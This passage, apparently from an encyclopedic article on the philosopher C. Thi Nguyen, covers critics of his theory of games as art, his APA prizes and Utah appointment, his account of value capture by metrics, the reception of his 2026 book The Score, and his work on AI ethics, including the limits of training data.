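Two philosophers criticised an earlier statement of the theory, the article "Games and the Art of Agency" (2019), from opposite directions. Millgram, in *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency* (2023), found the idea of a library of agency plausible but thought the library had gaps, because games give players their goals, while in life people have to work out what goals to pursue. Elisabeth Camp, in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, argued that human agency is fluid outside games too, which makes games look more like life and both look riskier. Nguyen replied to Millgram in *Games Unlike Life* (2023) that players do deliberate about goals when they reflect on which games to play. They do, but choosing among goals that designers have already written seems easier than working out what to want from a career or a marriage.

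The reviewer for The Philosophers' Magazine had a related doubt, and wondered whether players really take on different agencies or just different ways of acting within one lasting agency. David Zvi Kalman, in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *In Defense of Wasting Time*, agreed with the book too much. If people can find aesthetic striving in every part of life, he asked, why single out what they usually call games? Quill Kukla made a similar point in the journal *Analysis* about IKEA, whose shops also steer what visitors do and want. Nguyen replies that a shop has to coax its visitors, while a game designer can simply announce that the first person to touch a certain tree wins. This separates games from shops, but it doesn't address challenges that people set themselves. Nguyen himself calls fly-fishing a game when an angler chooses to use only floating flies and so catches fewer fish.

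Alva Noë, in *Strange Games, Puppy Play and Exhaustive Intelligibility* (2021), doubted that good games could be art, because art is ambiguous and disrupts ordinary habits, while games have clear goals and train people for work. Nguyen's best counterexample is the board game *Root*, in which industrialists, revolutionaries and warmongers fight over the same woodland, each under different rules. A player who takes a new role each time discovers how much the previous role kept them from seeing.

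### Utah and the prizes

Oxford University Press published *Games* on 23 April 2020, when Nguyen was about to leave Utah Valley University. By July he was an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Utah in Salt Lake City, according to Bookshop.org's author note for the book. In September 2019 the department had posted an advertisement, *Assistant or Associate Professor in Philosophy*, for someone to start on 1 July 2020 and work on practical reasoning, ideally where philosophy meets digital technology. The date and subject fit Nguyen, but the advertisement alone doesn't establish that he took this post. His faculty profile also lists him as an adjunct associate professor in the university's Division of Games.

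The American Philosophical Association gave the article and the book a prize each. "Games and the Art of Agency", published in *The Philosophical Review*, won the 2020 Article Prize, which is for the best article by a younger scholar in the previous two years. The judges, quoted in the Blog of the APA's *C. Thi Nguyen Awarded the 2020 Article Prize*, called it "remarkably original and wide-ranging" and valued both its insight into human agency and its defence of games as art. The *Philosopher's Annual* also included it in its 2019 selection of ten outstanding articles, according to the University of Utah.

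*Games: Agency as Art* won the 2021 Book Prize. The association awards the $4,000 prize in odd-numbered years for the best book by a younger scholar published in the previous two years. According to Daily Nous' *APA Issues Several Prizes* (2021), the judges praised the book's account of how players develop themselves as agents and its criticism of gamification, and thought readers outside philosophy would also find it rewarding. The two awards are easy to confuse because a University of Utah notice of the Book Prize mistakenly gives the book the article's title.

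## Value capture, The Score and AI ethics, 2020 to 2026

*Games* ends with the criticism of gamification that the prize judges praised. Gamification adds points, ranks and other game features to activities that are not games. Nguyen feared that people who wanted goals as clear as those in games for the rest of life would simplify what they cared about to get such goals.

Nguyen examined one case in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*. Jane McGonigal, a leading advocate of gamification, holds that points and levels can make dull tasks fun. Nguyen replies that the extra motivation comes from replacing the task's goal with a simpler one. In a game this does little harm, because the designer invented the goal and the players drop it afterwards. But people already have reasons for talking to each other, such as persuading someone, making a friend or understanding something. Twitter (now X) counts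 likes, retweets and followers. A like usually records a first impression, and hardly anyone goes back weeks later to like a tweet that slowly changed their mind. People who judge their tweets by likes will therefore tend to write things that readers enjoy at once, often because those readers already agree.

People can take on such a score even when they hate it. Disney ranked its hospitality workers on leaderboards by how fast they worked. Productivity rose, but so did injuries. The workers called the system the "electronic whip" and said they couldn't help being motivated by it.

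Nguyen says that gamification happens only when scores become people's main motive, so its effect on public discussion depends on how many Twitter users are motivated this way. He cites a 2017 finding that tweets full of moral emotion are more likely to go viral. This is evidence of which tweets score highly, but not of how many users tweet mainly for the score. *Why Twitter does not gamify communication*, published in the journal *Inquiry*, is a reply to his thesis.

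### How a measure replaces a value

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) gives the general account. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution, or something else in the person's surroundings, offers an explicit version of one of those values, usually simpler and often a number. The person adopts that version unaltered and lets it dominate their reasoning about that part of life. This can also happen to groups.

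One of Nguyen's relatives took a long European holiday with two old friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily totals. Nguyen guesses that steps were easier to keep in mind because they came with a score, and that the friends never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

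Another of his cases is a student who enters graduate school in philosophy out of a love of wisdom, and leaves wanting publications in highly ranked journals and a job at a highly ranked university. The student may still sincerely say that they value "truth, wisdom and understanding". But they judge an article by the journal's rank and the number of citations, and they write more articles like the ones that did well, even if the work bores them. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the student keeps the old value in the abstract but uses the metric to apply it. In wholesale capture, the student would also describe their values differently. A student who has no settled idea of good philosophy can also adopt the ranking as a shortcut, and so avoid the slow and often painful work of forming one.

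People can use a ranking or other measure without being captured by it. Someone who wants to work for immigration reform may prefer a prestigious law school because its name will bring influence, but still weigh its rank against how well it would prepare them for activism. A Fitbit wearer may stop after a few months to ask whether they feel any better. Both still check the measure against what they wanted from it. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started out this way with a Fitbit but realized years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

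Much of his evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often visited them, talked to people and read about each school's mission. Some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served the local community, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants chose mainly by rank. Schools that kept to a distinctive mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their missions and worked on the figures that count most in the ranking formula, such as the grades and test scores of new students.

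The schools were responding to incentives, and to some extent so were the applicants, since employers also look at the rankings. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and concluded that a majority cared about rank for its own sake. But it is hard to tell from these discussions whether someone values a rank for itself or only for what it will get them. An example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry is more convincing. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about their rank, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

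### Why an accurate metric can still do harm

Nguyen thinks that replacing bad metrics with better ones would not solve the problem, but his explanation has changed. In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, Nguyen (2021) said that people who internalise metrics damage their own autonomy. By 2024 he had set that argument aside, partly because many people freely choose metrics that seem to help them do what they want. For example, they buy a Fitbit because they know the score will get them to exercise. He also found that his argument did not withstand feminist philosophers' criticisms of idealised pictures of autonomy. He is still undecided whether a better version is possible.

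Nguyen's 2024 argument concerns how well a value fits the person who holds it. He takes its main premise from Elijah Millgram, who had found gaps in Nguyen's "library of agency". Millgram holds that people find out which goals suit them by living with those goals for a while. He treats interest and engagement as signs of a good fit and boredom as a sign of a bad one. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the sport's difficulty scale, as most beginners do, and his climbing days were full of exhaustion and dread. Later he looked for elegant climbs and did them as delicately as he could, and he came home restored. Difficulty was the wrong goal for him, even if the ratings were accurate.

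An institution can't let each person adjust its measures like this. Nguyen illustrates this with an example from *Trust in Numbers*, Theodore Porter's history of quantification. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller where the soil was rich. Only people who knew the local soil, weather and game could judge its size. Distant officials couldn't manage such a measure, and as governments centralised they turned to the acre. Anyone can measure an acre, but an acre of desert counts the same as an acre of river valley.

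The acre is an accurate measure, but it leaves out local knowledge because a large institution needs measures that strangers can apply, compare and add up. Nguyen thinks this is true even of a well-meaning charity, so his argument doesn't assume that institutions want to control anyone. He gives his own students written comments as well as grades. He can fit the comments to a future nurse or journalist, but an administrator can't average them. Someone who adopts an institution's metric as a personal value is therefore adopting a measure that its makers carefully tailored to administrators' needs.

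Public oversight can narrow the measures further. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen starts from Onora O'Neill's argument that experts who must explain themselves to the public will make up reasons the public can follow. He thinks the experts may also limit themselves to actions they can justify to outsiders. For years the organisation Charity Navigator rated charities mainly by their overhead, the money they spent on staff and administration. Low overhead sounds efficient to donors, but charities competing for a good rating ended up with too few staff to do their work well. Even accurate overhead figures could have had this effect. Nguyen still wants public oversight where there is good reason to suspect corruption, and thinks societies can only make painful compromises between trust and transparency.

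Nguyen's argument about fit has a gap. He says captured people can be wholehearted and energetic, like a capitalist who is "all-in for money". If engagement is a sign that a value fits, this person's values seem to fit very well. Nguyen could answer that the pleasure of a rising score makes it harder to notice what is missing. His work on clarity supports that answer, though he wrote it for a different purpose.

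### Why people take metrics to heart

In "The Seductions of Clarity", Nguyen explains why people often care about the metrics they use in reports and grant applications, even though they could use them without caring. He points to the shortcut of ending an inquiry once the answer seems clear, which he also discusses in "Hostile Epistemology". But an answer can seem clear to people who don't understand it. Conspiracy theories give their believers this feeling of clarity by explaining everything, and Nguyen thinks institutional numbers can also produce it.

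At a university where Nguyen once worked, departments had to enter their students' test results under official learning outcomes. When he entered new scores, the database automatically updated the outcomes for his department and the whole university. The university counted these outcomes as evidence for "core values" such as community and engagement. Nguyen could see how everything connected, and could produce evidence of good teaching with very little effort. He could easily feel that he understood how well the students were learning, and stop asking whether the scores measured a good education.

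Shared metrics also save people from explaining themselves. It is hard to tell a stranger why a sour cabbage casserole is so comforting on a bleak day, but two academics who both care about citation counts understand each other immediately. Nguyen advises people to be suspicious of ideas that seem too clear, as many already are of snacks that taste a little too good. He presents his account of clarity as a plausible hypothesis. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe claims in a legible font, which suggests that people can mistake ease for truth, but this doesn't show that ease also makes them adopt a metric as a value.

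### Borrowed values and common measures

Nguyen accepts that people get their values from others, including parents, teachers, friends and institutions, and objects only to adopting those values unchanged. A friend taught him to enjoy the thrill of live jazz improvisation, and he then developed his own reasons for loving the music. He suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had still valued exactly what she did. A Fitbit wearer, by contrast, can't change how the device counts steps. Nguyen compares adopting its score as a value to agreeing to an iPhone's licence, which the user can accept or reject but can't edit.

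This answers the objection in the case of friends. But religious believers who try to follow a creed exactly as they received it would also count as captured under Nguyen's definition, and many of them would deny that they had lost anything. Nguyen claims that value capture involves a loss, not that it is always wrong, so he could say that the loss is worthwhile for these believers.

In *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Nguyen grants that bureaucracies also need rules based on common measures to treat people fairly. He discusses the American drink-driving limit of 0.08% blood alcohol. Some people are impaired below the limit and others are not impaired above it, but anyone with a breathalyser gets about the same result, and no one has found an equally repeatable way to test for impairment itself.

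Nguyen distinguishes value capture from value swamping, in which people let shared targets they helped to set dominate their own values. In a slightly fictionalised example, he joins other humanities faculty in defending their departments from budget cuts. They agree to seek 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also like to ask for creative work and a variety of intellectual interests, but the group has no way to track these over the years as its representatives change. Value swamping occurs if the members then let the two targets dominate their own idea of what the humanities need.

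He therefore recommends value federalism. Nguyen thinks people should share some values and keep others local or personal, much as countries make some laws nationally and leave others to cities. A single precise target may be worth its drawbacks for carbon emissions or vaccination. He sees much less to gain from everyone agreeing on what counts as fitness or good music. This is sensible advice about what to value, but it doesn't remove the incentives. A young philosopher whose job depends on publishing in ranked journals has to aim at those journals, even if they privately care about something else.

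### *The Score*

Penguin Press published *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* on 13 January 2026. According to Kirkus Reviews, Nguyen opens by asking, "Is this the game you really want to be playing?" He explores the question through rock climbing, where a friend told him to savour the movement, and through academic publishing, where rankings confer prestige on journals. He asks why scores bring so much joy in games and so little in institutions. According to Publishers Weekly, his answer is that keeping score in games creates the conditions for players to solve problems creatively, while in institutions it makes policies rigid and distorts values.

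The theory of striving play helps to explain the difference. A player wants points for an evening, for the sake of the struggle, and can choose a game with different scoring the next day. A grade average or citation count stays with a person for years and is supposed to measure something they already cared about. Nguyen could change how he judged his climbing because he was free to ignore the difficulty scale, but a student can't change how a university calculates grades.

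The book received warm reviews. Penguin Random House quotes *The New York Times* calling it a "mind-expanding exploration of the philosophy of games". According to the University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026), Becca Rothfeld praised it in *The Washington Post* as "exuberantly eclectic". The encyclopedia entry *The Score (book)* reports that Tim Clare also praised it in *The Guardian* and that Simon Ings gave it four stars out of five in *The Daily Telegraph*.

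W. Eric Martin (2026), who writes about board games, was less satisfied. In *Book Review*, he complained that Nguyen often conflates games with other systems. The complaint applies less to the academic papers, where Nguyen carefully separates games from gamified activities, but the book's subtitle does refer to the rest of life as a game. Martin also warned readers not to expect a self-help book, because near the end Nguyen says of escaping other people's games, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here." An admiring reviewer quoted by the publisher faulted the subtitle for making a profound book sound like self-help.

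Nguyen's account makes an easy answer unlikely, because institutions will keep using a ranking, for the reasons he gives, even if one person stops caring about it. He also doesn't want institutions to give up measurement altogether. In *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, he and Mounk discuss how metrics help institutions as well as harm them, so the interview's title is an exaggeration.

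### Artificial intelligence and institutional data

In *The Limits of Data*, Nguyen recounts asking a researcher who was developing AI to make "good art" how the team had defined it. They were using Netflix's data on hours of engagement. Nguyen objected that this might favour addictive work over good work. The researchers said they would use a better measure if he could show them a large dataset that had one. Nguyen thinks it very unlikely that such a dataset will ever exist.

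To train a model to predict success, engineers need many past cases that people have already labeled as successes or failures. The AI ethicists Sina Fazelpour and David Danks discuss algorithms that predict how well students will do. Administrators chose the targets and mostly defined success by graduation and drop-out rates, leaving out mental health and friendships. Nguyen points out that universities can easily record how quickly students graduate, but have no repeatable way to record whether they become more thoughtful. A model could therefore predict graduation very accurately without helping to identify which students will become wiser or more curious. He worries that people who weren't involved in the training will forget this and assume the model predicts success itself. He returns to the problem in *The Score*, where, according to the University of Utah, he explains how institutions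 limit the data they collect. Models trained on that data are likely to have the same limits.

The categories in a dataset matter as well as the targets. The international system for classifying causes of death and disease has separate entries for falls from beds, chairs, wheelchairs and commodes. It has two entries for falls in nature, one for cliffs and another for everything else, including trees and haystacks. A model trained only on those codes could not learn how falling from a tree differs from falling off a haystack.

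Stephen Downes objects that data lose context only when someone combines them from many people in many settings, and that data about one person in one setting can keep it. Nguyen could agree, since he is writing about institutions that need to combine data. But the objection matters for AI, because a system that works with one student's essays doesn't have to reduce them to a grade. Language models also learn from ordinary prose, which can include detailed comments that grades leave out. Nguyen's argument applies better to the targets developers use to decide whether a model has improved, since developers still have to choose something they can measure across many cases.

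*The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology, supports much of the essay but adds that some sorting of people into categories is necessary, which Nguyen also accepts. He asks people who use a dataset to find out who chose its categories and whose interests they serve, and to consult local experts. He admits that relying on experts can allow corruption.

By then Nguyen's work on technology had brought him attention outside philosophy, and Vox put him on its 2024 "Future Perfect 50" list of people working for a better future. On 2 December 2025 the University of Utah announced him as one of twelve new faculty fellows in its Responsible AI Initiative, a $100 million programme that began in 2023. The renewable three-year fellowships carry awards of up to $75,000. The SCI Institute's *One-U RAI Welcomes 12 New Faculty Fellows Driving Responsible AI Across Disciplines*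 and his faculty profile both list him as an associate professor. He planned a course for both philosophy and computing students, a certificate in AI ethics, and a research centre for AI and data ethics. "One-sided pedagogies are usually flawed," he said, and he wanted to connect ethical theories directly to software design.

Nguyen and Jeff Phillips, a computer scientist at the university, led a one-day workshop on AI and ethics on 3 April 2026. About 75 people came, Hermans reports in *U researchers confront urgent AI ethics questions*. One participant, the physician Ryan Metcalf, was studying how AI could help doctors decide who needs a blood transfusion without overriding their judgment. Yuree Noh, a political scientist who was using AI to analyse data on censorship worldwide, worried that a model's biases could affect which countries receive aid. Nguyen and Phillips held the workshop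 partly to bring together researchers for the course they were building, the university's first on AI and ethics listed in both philosophy and computing. The university reported on their new interdisciplinary class on 29 September 2026.
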